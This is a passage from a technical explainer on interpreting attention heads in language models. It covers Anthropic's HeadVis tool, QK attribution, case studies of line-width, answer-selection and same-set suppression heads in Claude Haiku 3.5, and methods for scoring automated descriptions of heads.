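The second head comes from the same study of line breaks. Many texts, such as old emails and scanned articles, start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To predict the breaks, a model has to work out the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit. In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 52 with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

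The model isn't given a character count, so its early layers have to compute one. Some heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention such a head still gives to the break therefore roughly indicates how far into the line the current token is. Different heads cover different distances, and their combined output estimates the position much better than any single head does.

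A separate but overlapping set of heads measures the width of completed lines. These line-width heads attend from one line break to the previous one, with help from the counting heads in the layer before. Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly with prose they had wrapped at fixed widths of 15 to 150 characters, and on that text a line-width head appears to do only one thing.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked what the counting heads did on a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section. If the heads start counting at "@@", inserting it into ordinary prose should disrupt their count. Adding it to the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length did disrupt the prediction of a line break.

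The researchers tested 180 unusual pairs of characters to see whether any such pair would have the same effect. Most changed the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few that sharply reduced this probability were mostly symbols used in code, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention away from the earlier line break. Reading examples from general text had suggested a specific intervention, and its result supported the interpretation.

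Luger and colleagues later opened one of the line-width heads in HeadVis. Its examples from general text showed three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Query token | Key token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split years | "1776", which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Line breaks | Two successive lines | A line break | The previous line break |

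The head's original description covered only the last row. A researcher could have run many more tests on wrapped prose and confirmed that description each time without finding the other two behaviours. Luger and colleagues report that the three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they read, but don't give the share for each. Their result therefore shows that the head does more than measure lines, but not whether measuring lines is a large or small part of what it does.

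### Checking whether the behaviours are separate

A head may handle tokens in the same way even if they look different to a reader. Split years and split words could easily be one behaviour, since in both cases the head connects pieces of something the tokenizer has broken up. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three directions can show whether they form groups.

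HeadVis took the token pairs with the highest value-weighted norms and collected three vectors for each: the query, the key, and the contribution that the head writes from the key token. It ran PCA separately on each set, then coloured the pairs using simple rules. For example, a pair counted as a year if the key token was "1" and the query token was a three-digit number immediately after it. In all three plots, years, words and line breaks formed distinct clusters. The rules didn't use the PCA results, so the colouring couldn't have produced these clusters.

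Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a test, because the directions with the most variation may not affect attention. Suppose that a head has the key (0, 3) at some token, and consider three invented queries:

| Query | Vector | Dot product with the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 3 |
| B | (−10, 1) | 3 |
| C | (10, −1) | −3 |

A PCA plot would place A and C close together and B far away, even though A and B give the key exactly the same score and C gives it a much lower one. The plot would therefore misrepresent which differences affect the head's scores. Clusters may also be separate only in directions that the plot leaves out.

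The plot is also biased because it contains only pairs with large contributions, so it would miss a behaviour in which the head always writes short vectors. Some separation is likely in any early layer, where the residual stream still mostly reflects the token itself. The vectors for "1", a line break and part of a word already differ before they reach the head. Running the same pairs through another head in that layer would show how much of the separation is specific to this head.

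Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, based on the plots and the obvious differences between the examples. For future work, they propose a stronger test, which is to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and show that together they reproduce the original head.

If the three behaviours are separate, the head could write in different directions for years, words and line lengths, so later layers may still be able to tell them apart from this head's output alone. With a polysemantic neuron, other neurons are needed to determine which meaning applies. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head performs the three behaviours independently or shares them with other heads.

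### The missing years

The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the "1", and the examples suggested that the head connects the two parts of any such year. QK attributions were consistent with this. They paired a feature for "1" at the key token with a feature for the particular three digits at the query token, and nothing in them suggested that the head handles only some of these years.

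Luger and colleagues then put different years into a fixed prompt and measured the head's attention from the last three digits to the "1". The attention was strong only for the years 1000 to 1986, so the description was wrong for the last 13 of the 1,000 years. They don't explain the cut-off, and because they used only one prompt, the cut-off might differ somewhat in other contexts.

A list of strongest examples can't directly show an exception like this, because it includes only cases where the head responds, such as "1776", and not cases where it fails to respond, such as "1994". A longer list would help only if a reader noticed that the 1990s were missing, a surprising absence given how often web pages mention that decade. Attributions have a similar limitation when researchers run them on pairs chosen for their high attention. Each one explains why the head attended in that case, but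 not how it would respond to a year that nobody tried.

To find such exceptions, a researcher has to turn the description into a rule and test every case it covers. The cases can come from a corpus or an artificial prompt. In a corpus, a program could find every "1" followed by a three-digit token, regardless of the head's attention there, and average the attention weight for each year. This would also show whether the cut-off holds across different contexts, though rare years might have too few examples.

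### Why these two heads were easier to read

The line-width head is in an early layer, so the words a viewer displays are a reasonable guide to what the head responds to. The rhyme head is harder to interpret because its match depends on sound, but a reader can still see the rhyme in the text. Each description was also specific enough to check. "It connects the two parts of a year" can be tested on "1994", whereas "it attends to relevant words" would fit almost anything.

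Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they call it about as clean an example as they have seen. They found it without much searching and expect there are more like it. But one head chosen for its clarity can't show how common such heads are, and Kissane and colleagues report that the features they examined in most of GPT-2 small's heads were much more mixed.

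Other researchers can now look for similar heads in open models. Lin and Chanin demonstrate the search in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. They sorted the heads by induction score and opened one with a high score. In a text that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attends from each part of the name to the part that followed it last time. This is literal induction, so the example shows that the search works but doesn't test whether HeadVis can reveal less obvious behaviour. Neuronpedia's page for *Llama3.3-70B-IT* lets users find heads by the same score, or by attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, or entropy.

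Neuronpedia added HeadVis in collaboration with Anthropic and announced updates to it on 10 July 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. As of early October 2026, no independent study appears to have used the tool to explain a head, so the accounts of the rhyme and line-width heads rest on Anthropic's own work. Outsiders can browse some of Claude Haiku 3.5's heads in the demo, but they can't repeat the year sweep because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They could try it on a similar head in an open model whose tokenizer also splits "1776" after the "1".

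## HeadVis: two heads that strongest examples did not explain

Two other heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 were much harder to describe than the rhyme and line-width heads. One helps the model pick the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other tends to attend between places that don't belong together. For both, reading top examples gave Luger and colleagues only a vague idea of what the head did. They made progress with QK attribution, a method that *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced to explain why a head attends where it does.

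### How QK attribution works

Anthropic's earlier method traced a prediction back through the model's features but took the attention weights as given. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The method showed that the prediction came from the first "Sally", but not why any head attended there.

QK attribution starts from the attention score, the number the head computes for a pair of tokens before the softmax. If *x_i* is the residual stream at the query token and *x_j* the residual stream at the key token, the score is

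$$s_{i,j} = \frac{x_i\, W^{QK} x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}, \qquad W^{QK} = W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. If a researcher writes *x_i* as a sum of parts, the score therefore splits into one term for each part, and the same holds for *x_j*. A sparse autoencoder provides the parts:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i$$

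Here *f_a(i)* is the activation of feature *a* at token *i*, *d_a* is the feature's direction, *b* is a constant vector, and *e_i* is the error, whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\frac{f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a W^{QK} d_c^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The activations depend on the text, while $d_a W^{QK} d_c^\top$ depends only on the head and the two features. Other terms involve the constant vector or the error on one side or both. All the terms add up to the score, and the viewer lists them by size.

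The example table below uses a variation on the Aunt Sally prompt: "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". The model predicts "Sue" next. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kamath and colleagues describe for heads attending from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

| At "Mary" ↓ / At "Sue" → | Token after "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | Any name | Constant | Error |
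|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The twenty entries sum to the score of 5.3. Most of it comes from two separate matches, ordinary induction on "Mary" and a link between two names of aunts or uncles. The entries that would mix the two are almost zero. The 0.7 comes from the constant on the query side, so it does not depend on the query token, and it reflects a general tendency to attend to names.

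An attribution is a calculation, so it still needs a causal test. In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the heads that mattered most, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

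### What the table leaves out

Part of the score usually comes from the error terms, which have no description. In the invented table they add up to 0.5, about a tenth of the score. Individual errors may be larger than this total suggests, because positive and negative errors can cancel out.

A large entry isn't always meaningful either. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads on an artificial task that required matching two hidden variables. When a head had enough dimensions for both variables, each query component interacted mainly with its counterpart in the key, but when it had too few, unrelated components interacted as well. A surprising feature pair in a real head could also be a side effect of having too few dimensions.

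*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into simpler components instead of using feature dictionaries. Its table therefore consists of pairs of weight components rather than pairs of features found in activations.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, complicates the formula because it rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. No single matrix *W^QK* then works for all pairs of positions, and the score depends partly on the distance between tokens, which isn't a feature of either residual stream vector. Kamath and colleagues say the method can be extended to such models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues do something similar in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They apply the rotation to the token vectors first, so they can use one matrix per head.

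The most important omission is competition between key tokens, which also limited the attribution for the rhyme head. If only two key tokens compete, one with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.88 when the other scores 3, but 0.12 when the other scores 7. Its attribution is the same in both cases. Similarly, the 0.7 for "any name" applies to every name in the text, so it can't explain why the head attended to "Sue" rather than another name.

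Researchers can run attributions for the competing tokens too, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which ones matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about scores between features, and applies a softmax across the possible key features before comparing them. Franco and colleagues measure how much each contribution changes the final attention weight, with all competing tokens included. They split the residual stream by the components that wrote to it, such as earlier heads, instead of by features.

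### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found the first of the two difficult heads with a question about the year the Second World War ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model correctly answered "B". A fairly small group of heads carried the information about "B" to the end of the prompt.

In these heads, a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B interacted with a feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacted with the constant on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt isn't multiple choice. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C. They report that the results supported this mechanism. They couldn't establish how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because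 much of that calculation was in the error terms.

Luger and colleagues then opened one of these heads in HeadVis and found no multiple-choice questions among its top examples. This didn't surprise them, because such questions are rare in general text and a whole head is unlikely to be dedicated to them. The multiple-choice prompt had revealed a real behavior of the head, but a description based on that prompt would have missed nearly all the text where the head attends most strongly.

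The top examples didn't suggest a better description. Luger and colleagues say this is typical of heads in the middle layers, where the tokens a head connects are less informative than in early layers. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed a single cloud rather than clusters like the line-width head's. The head could have one behaviour, or several that the plot doesn't separate.

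QK and OV attributions on ordinary text revealed more. The OV circuit did the same thing in every example, copying content from the key token much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched features for content marked as relevant with features for being about to produce that content:

| Text | What the key token's features mark | What the query token's features anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | The correct answer | Giving that answer |
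| Sentiment classification | Content relevant to the classification | Producing the matching content |
| Dialogue between two speakers | Content relevant to the next part of the dialogue | Producing the matching content |

Luger and colleagues concluded that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. Selecting an answer would be one case of this.

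### One behaviour or many similar ones

The three kinds of text activate different features. The query feature for multiple-choice answers, for example, never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might have one general behaviour, or many separate ones that happen to look alike in a table.

To distinguish these possibilities, Luger and colleagues multiplied the directions of the "correct answer" feature and other features by the head's key matrix, then compared the results by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

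Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which are perpendicular. If the key matrix keeps the first and third entries and drops the second, both become (1, 0). Every query then gives them the same score, so the head can't distinguish them.

The answer-selection head appears to do something similar. Its key matrix brought together features that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The features it placed closest to "correct answer" marked relevant content in other contexts and weren't specific to multiple choice. The same happened on the query side. For comparison, Luger and colleagues looked for the features that interact most strongly with a "year" feature in the line-width head. These were all about years too, as one would expect if that head handles years separately.

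The test is better evidence that the behaviour is general than the resemblance between examples, because it concerns the head's weights. If the head treats these features alike, a query for a multiple-choice answer should also attend to content marked as relevant for another reason. The two never occur together in ordinary text, but a researcher could add one of the features artificially and see whether the head attends as predicted.

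There are two reasons for caution. First, the dictionary has ten million features, so some will be close to any given direction by chance, and the result depends on whether the nearest ones share a meaning. Second, judging that depends on the features' descriptions, and "relevant content" is broad enough to fit many of them. Kissane and colleagues found the same ambiguity with the "context" head in GPT-2 small.

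Luger and colleagues' "best guess" is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They had run attributions on only a handful of examples and hadn't surveyed the head systematically. They also had no description precise enough to check against every example for exceptions, so they could only observe that everything so far fitted the same loose template. They say they are "nowhere near a complete description" of what the head computes.

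The behaviour may be hard to explain partly because it has no short description. A head can match queries and keys along many independent directions at once, and Luger and colleagues suggest that the answer-selection head might be a single unit that needs many of them. Methods that give each unit one output direction, such as sparse autoencoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention, would split such a behaviour into many narrow features, and a researcher would not see that they belong together.

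### The same-set suppression head

For the second difficult head, the top query and key tokens listed by HeadVis were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. The individual examples were confusing. In one, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

That example ruled out the explanation that the head connects teams with their own players. Luger and colleagues wrote short texts to test whether it did the opposite. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the one country in a list that wasn't European.

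They then generated 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in a certain country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the cities would do this in about 20% of the sentences.

The head's queries and keys showed the same relationship. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country from the text "The country" followed by its name, and a key for each city from a similar short sentence. They subtracted the average over all countries from the queries, and the average over all cities from the keys. This removed whatever the countries, or the cities, had in common. The mean cosine similarities were:

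| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, a country's representation is slightly similar to those of its own cities. The head's query and key matrices reverse this, so the country's query points away from its cities' keys. The query is close to neutral towards foreign cities, so Luger and colleagues call the behaviour same-set suppression.

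The head can attend strongly to a foreign city because the other cities have low scores, even if nothing raises the foreign city's own score. If the foreign city has a score of 0, the other four cities have scores of −2, and all other tokens get negligible weight, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.65 and the others get 0.09 each. A QK attribution for the foreign city alone wouldn't explain this, because the low scores belong to the other four. The real scores also include anything the subtraction removed, such as a general tendency to attend from countries to cities.

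Kamath and colleagues had found heads in the same model that respond to mismatches. If a prompt asks whether a banana is red, these "discordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana", and attend less if the colour is yellow. They help the model answer "No". The function of the same-set suppression head is less clear, because Luger and colleagues studied where it attends but didn't describe what it writes.

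Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 does nearly the reverse. According to *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, it attends from a token to other tokens in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", but not to copies of the token itself. Its rules are easy to state in terms of tokens.

The original examples were still hard to interpret, even with the results on constructed sentences. Some weren't about places, and in others all the places were in one region, so there was no odd one out. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head. They think same-set suppression is a real part of what it does with places, but doesn't fully explain even the examples about places.

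### Why the head attended from "Ivory" to "a"

One of the top examples seemed unrelated to sets of places. There, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

QK attribution connected the example with the others. The strongest interaction was between a feature for Ivory Coast at the query token and a feature for Zambia at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. The head was again linking two things from different sets, but here the country that didn't fit was the one attending, whereas in the constructed sentences the country attended to the city that didn't fit.

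Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The word "a" comes before the name, so the causal mask keeps its vector the same in every version, and the drop from 0.87 to 0.08 must come from the new name. The drop fits the description well, since Zambia and Lusaka belong with the Zambian feature. The median for the other countries fits less well. They are just as unrelated to the text as Ivory Coast, yet at least half of them gave "a" less than a third of the weight. Same-set suppression helps explain why Zambia scores so low, but something else must explain Ivory Coast's high score.

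Luger and colleagues then asked how a Zambian feature had reached the word "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so they ranked all the heads by their attention from "a" to that token and found an earlier head that attended there. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the same-set suppression head's keys respond to. This is an example of K-composition, in which one head's output changes a later head's keys.

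The name swaps tested only the query side of this account. The evidence for the key side comes from the attributions and the earlier head's OV circuit. To test the key side directly, a researcher could replace "chikumbuso" with a word unrelated to Zambia, or remove the earlier head's output at "a", and see whether attention from "Ivory" falls.

### A position's vector is not its token

A viewer prints "a" at that position, but the head's key depends on the whole residual stream vector there, which by then also contains information about Zambia. The query likewise depends on more than the printed token "Ivory". The causal mask prevents the vector there from containing information about the later word "Coast", so the Ivory Coast feature must reflect only "Ivory" and the text before it.

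Brunner and colleagues had raised this problem in their study of BERT. They pointed out that heads attend between vectors that mix information from several words, and that some studies, including those by Vig and by Clark and colleagues, describe this as attention between words. To measure the mixing in 408 sentence pairs, they calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input token, then expressed each token's influence as a share of the total.

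| After layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, a position's own token typically accounts for only about a tenth of the influence on its vector. This is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's layers mostly preserve a token's existing vector. They measured mixing within a single layer, and in later layers the preserved vector already contains information from other tokens.

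After this mixing, the vector usually still identifies the printed token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input, and it picked out the correct token from its sentence 93% of the time. But a particular head may use other information in the vector.

The percentages for BERT can't be applied directly to Claude Haiku 3.5, because BERT's tokens can receive information from later words as well as earlier ones. The percentages also measure sensitivity to small changes, which isn't the same as the amount of information a vector contains. On average, BERT's vectors depended most on neighbouring words, so reading the words around a key token often gives a better idea of what its vector contains. Reading them wouldn't have helped with "a", because nothing in "we've had a real laugh" suggests Zambia.

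QK attribution can reveal such information. Without a feature dictionary, a researcher can still change earlier words while leaving the query and key tokens alone. If the attention between those two tokens changes a lot, the head may be responding to something earlier layers copied into one of their positions. The attention weight could also change because a competing key token's score changed, so the researcher should compare the pre-softmax scores as well as the weights.

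## Letting a language model describe a head from its examples

Luger and colleagues wrote new sentences, swapped names and ran attributions to get a partial description of one head. Neuronpedia has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads, too many to study that way. It is quicker to give a head's strongest examples to a language model and ask what they have in common. The model will write a plausible description whether or not the head has a simple function, so the description needs to be tested.

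The usual test comes from research on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. For an attention head, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over a corpus and collect the token pairs that rank highest by some measure of the head's activity.
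2. Mark the query and key tokens in each text, and ask a language model for a one-sentence description of the pattern.
3. Give a language model only that description and some new texts, and have it predict what the head does there.
4. Compare the predictions with the head's real behaviour.

The score can be the share of correct predictions if they are yes-or-no answers, or their correlation with the real values if they are numbers. A description that fits the original examples by coincidence will usually score badly on new ones. A correct description can also score badly if the predicting model misreads it or can't apply it.

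### How Transformer Debugger shows token pairs

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating small language models. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists among the questions it can help answer "Why does attention head H attend to token T for this prompt?" InfoQ (2024) reported that the release included top-activating examples for attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

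The tool's explainer for heads ranks pairs of tokens by a single number, which can be the attention weight, the value-weighted norm or another quantity the code can calculate. It pools the highest-ranked pairs from each text and keeps the highest overall, so every example can come from a single text.

This selection step includes the first token, so if it is given unfiltered attention weights, the list fills with first tokens attending to themselves.

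The explainer prints a separate copy of the text for each query-key pair it selects, with double square brackets around the query token and double asterisks around the key token. A token that attends to itself gets both. The instructions include a note that a head can't attend to later tokens and a request for one sentence describing what the head attends to and from where.

The tool's prompt for neurons lists an activation from 0 to 10 for each token, but the prompt for heads leaves out the numbers, so the language model can't distinguish a weight of 0.95 from one of 0.4. The prompt for heads also includes no pairs that the head didn't attend to, which could have ruled out an overly broad description.

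The fixed sentence form also creates a risk that the explainer will write confident descriptions from unsuitable data. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page shows 20 descriptions that OpenAI models, mostly GPT-4o, wrote with this explainer. All 20 are for sparse autoencoder features instead of heads, and 17 of those features are from the residual stream. A residual stream feature doesn't attend to anything, but each one still has a sentence about what it "attends to". Eleven of the 20 descriptions mention the start of the text, and several describe the first token as attending to later words, which a causal mask makes impossible. These descriptions can't show how well the explainer works on real heads.

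### When a head activates a neuron

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) replaced the head's output vector with a single number: how much the head activates one neuron. They chose next-token neurons, whose output direction closely matches the vector of one vocabulary token. When the "as" neuron is active, for instance, the model is more likely to predict "as". They used the 40 best-matching neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

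For each neuron, Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 with the highest activation. They trimmed as much as possible from the start of each text while keeping at least 80% of its original activation, and discarded any text still longer than 100 tokens. They then scored each head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and counted the head as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

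The examples are therefore the strongest for the neuron, not for the head. Because the head can be inactive on some of them, the describing model also sees texts that don't activate the head, which Transformer Debugger's prompt lacks. Neo and colleagues kept only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's texts, and showed GPT-4 both the active and the inactive texts. One head was active before the last word of "as early as" and "as high as", but not before the last word of "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4 wrote that this head responds to phrases giving an approximate time, a range or a comparison. Two other heads activate the "number" neuron, one in rankings such as "number one" and the other in phrases such as "passport number".

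GPT-4 saw these texts without any marked key tokens. Its descriptions cover when a head contributes to a neuron, not where the head attends.

To test a description, Neo and colleagues collected ten new top texts for the neuron from a separate part of the Pile. GPT-4 read the description and predicted whether the head would be active on each text. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, against about 0.5 for random guessing. Showing GPT-4 ten or thirty examples instead of twenty gave 0.571 and 0.565. Scores were significantly better than a random baseline in all the GPT-2 and Pythia models tested, so the descriptions contain some information. Several heads had high scores, but the average description was only slightly better than a guess.

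GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might do better. In the earlier work on neurons, OpenAI found that more capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher on average, though GPT-4 still did worse than people.

The scores also depend on an ambiguous formula. Neo and colleagues describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the formula they print is

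$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, and *TN* and *FN* are the same for "no". The formula averages the share of "yes" answers that were correct and the share of "no" answers that were correct. If GPT-4 gives only one kind of answer, one of these shares is undefined and the other becomes the score.

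Suppose a head is active on seven of the ten texts, and its description is so vague that GPT-4 always answers "yes". The true positive rate is 1 and the true negative rate is 0, so their average is 0.5, as it should be for a useless description. The printed formula gives 0.7. Neo and colleagues probably did use the printed formula, because they included a rule about undefined halves. They would not have needed that rule if they had averaged the true positive and true negative rates, which are always defined when the test texts include both classes, and they dropped the cases where the texts did not.

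GPT-4 failed to describe one recognisable group of heads, which were active only when the text repeated an earlier phrase and the current token was about to complete it, much like induction heads. GPT-4 wrote that they respond to "a more complex context", or noted that the active texts were longer. The extra length was often a side effect of the shortening step, presumably because cutting the first copy of the phrase would have reduced the activation. Each text repeated a different phrase, so the active texts had no words in common. An induction score would find such heads easily, so it is useful to compute one before asking for a description.

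Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it wasn't. The changes were small, perhaps because other heads compensated. This result supports the link between the head and the neuron, but it is weaker evidence for GPT-4's description of the head, because the comparison groups the texts by the head's measured activity rather than by that description.

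### Predicting a pattern from 0 to 10

He and colleagues used a more detailed test for Low-Rank Sparse Attention, which splits each layer's heads into thousands of units with one output direction each. GPT-4o wrote a description from eight of a unit's strongest contexts. It then predicted the unit's activation on every token in four top contexts and four random ones, using whole numbers from 0 to 10.

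The test has two versions. In one, GPT-4o predicts how active the unit is at each token. In the other, it sees a marked query token and predicts how much each token up to that point contributes to the unit's activation there. The second version tests where the unit gets its information, but because the query token is already marked, GPT-4o doesn't have to predict whether the unit is active there. The instructions also forbid negative numbers, so GPT-4o can't predict that a key token lowers the activation.

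The baseline was a set of sparse autoencoder features for the same attention layers of Pythia-160M, with about 100 units or features in each group. As reported earlier, the two groups did about equally well, but the descriptions could still be poor for both.

Scores fell in deeper layers for both methods. He et al. suggest that deeper units may be more polysemantic, or that automated description may struggle with long-range dependencies. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because each score depends on the unit, the description and GPT-4o's predictions together.

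A description can also predict a unit's behavior well without distinguishing it from other units. He et al. list three units in layer 6 with the same description, "Abbreviations in parentheses". The units may respond to different abbreviations or write different things, but a reader can't tell from the descriptions.

### Why the test texts matter

A hypothetical head shows how much the score depends on the choice of test texts. The head attends from a unit of measurement to the number before it, with weights above 0.9 for temperatures and around 0.5 for other units, as in "5 km", so all its strongest examples are temperatures. The table compares three descriptions on ten strongest examples, ten mid-range examples with other units, and ten random query tokens. The head is idle at all the random tokens, but four of them have a number earlier in the text.

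| Description | Strongest | Mid-range | Random | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a temperature unit to the number before it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 of 30 |
| From any token to the most recent number | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 of 30 |
| From a unit of measurement to the number before it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 30 |

All three descriptions get full marks when they are scored only on the strongest examples. Mid-range examples lower the first description's score because it is too narrow, and random examples lower the second's because it is too broad.

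Random texts don't replace the mid-range ones. A test that combines top and random contexts, like the one He and colleagues used, would give the narrow description a perfect score here unless a random text happened to contain a distance or a weight. Only about 1% of the units in a layer of their Pythia model contribute at each token, so random contexts mostly test whether a description correctly predicts inactivity. Sampling from bands of attention weight would supply the missing mid-range cases.

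The mix of test cases also affects the total. If a head is active at 1% of query tokens, the description "this head never attends to anything" is right for 99% of a random sample. Computing accuracy separately on active and inactive cases, then averaging the two, prevents such a description from scoring well. The table's narrow description would then score 75%, the broad one 80%, and "never" 50%.

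Neo and colleagues' test has a different gap, because all its texts strongly activate the same neuron. It can't show whether the head also responds to the described phrases when the neuron is less active, or does something unrelated on other texts. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the top of each neuron's activation range. The test does include texts on which the head is inactive, so it can catch a description that covers too many phrases ending in "as".

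Even a well-balanced test can miss a small exception. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 connects the "1" of a year to the next three digits, but only up to 1986. A description that covers every year from 1000 to 1999 would be right for 98.7% of them. A test of ten of those years, chosen at random, would have only a 12% chance of including any of the 13 exceptions.

Looking for counterexamples is more efficient than enlarging the random sample. OpenAI raised the scores of its neuron descriptions by asking GPT-4 to suggest counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and revising the description. For the measurement head, a language model could suggest "5 km" to test the narrow description and "12 people" to test the broad one. The head's attention on those phrases would then show whether either description is wrong, whichever examples the first description came from.

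## Studying heads without picking their strongest examples

Counterexamples can correct a description of a head, but the first draft still depends on the strongest examples. Some researchers avoid ranking examples. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out what heads do from their weights. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, collected millions of attention patterns and grouped them by shape.

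Elhelo and Geva raise three objections to studying a head through the texts it responds to:

- A head can behave differently on different texts, so any selection may miss some of its functions.
- A thorough search could mean running the model on its whole training corpus, which is expensive, and impossible if the developer hasn't released the data.
- The examples are often hard to interpret and can mislead the reader.

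Earlier cases support the first and third objections. In one, the twenty top examples for an invented head all showed a behaviour that made up 0.1% of its active cases. The amount of computation is less of a problem if a sample is enough. Vig and Belinkov needed only one pass through 100,000 sentences.

### A table from tokens to tokens

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, multiplies three matrices:

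$$M = E\, W^{OV}\, U$$

Each row of *E* is the vector with which a vocabulary token enters the residual stream. *W^OV* is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and each column of *U* corresponds to a possible next token. The entry of *M* in row *s* and column *t* estimates how much the head raises the logit of *t* when it attends to *s*. Gould and colleagues had used a similar calculation to find successor heads, as had McDougall and colleagues to study L10H7. MAPS applies it to every head and to many relations.

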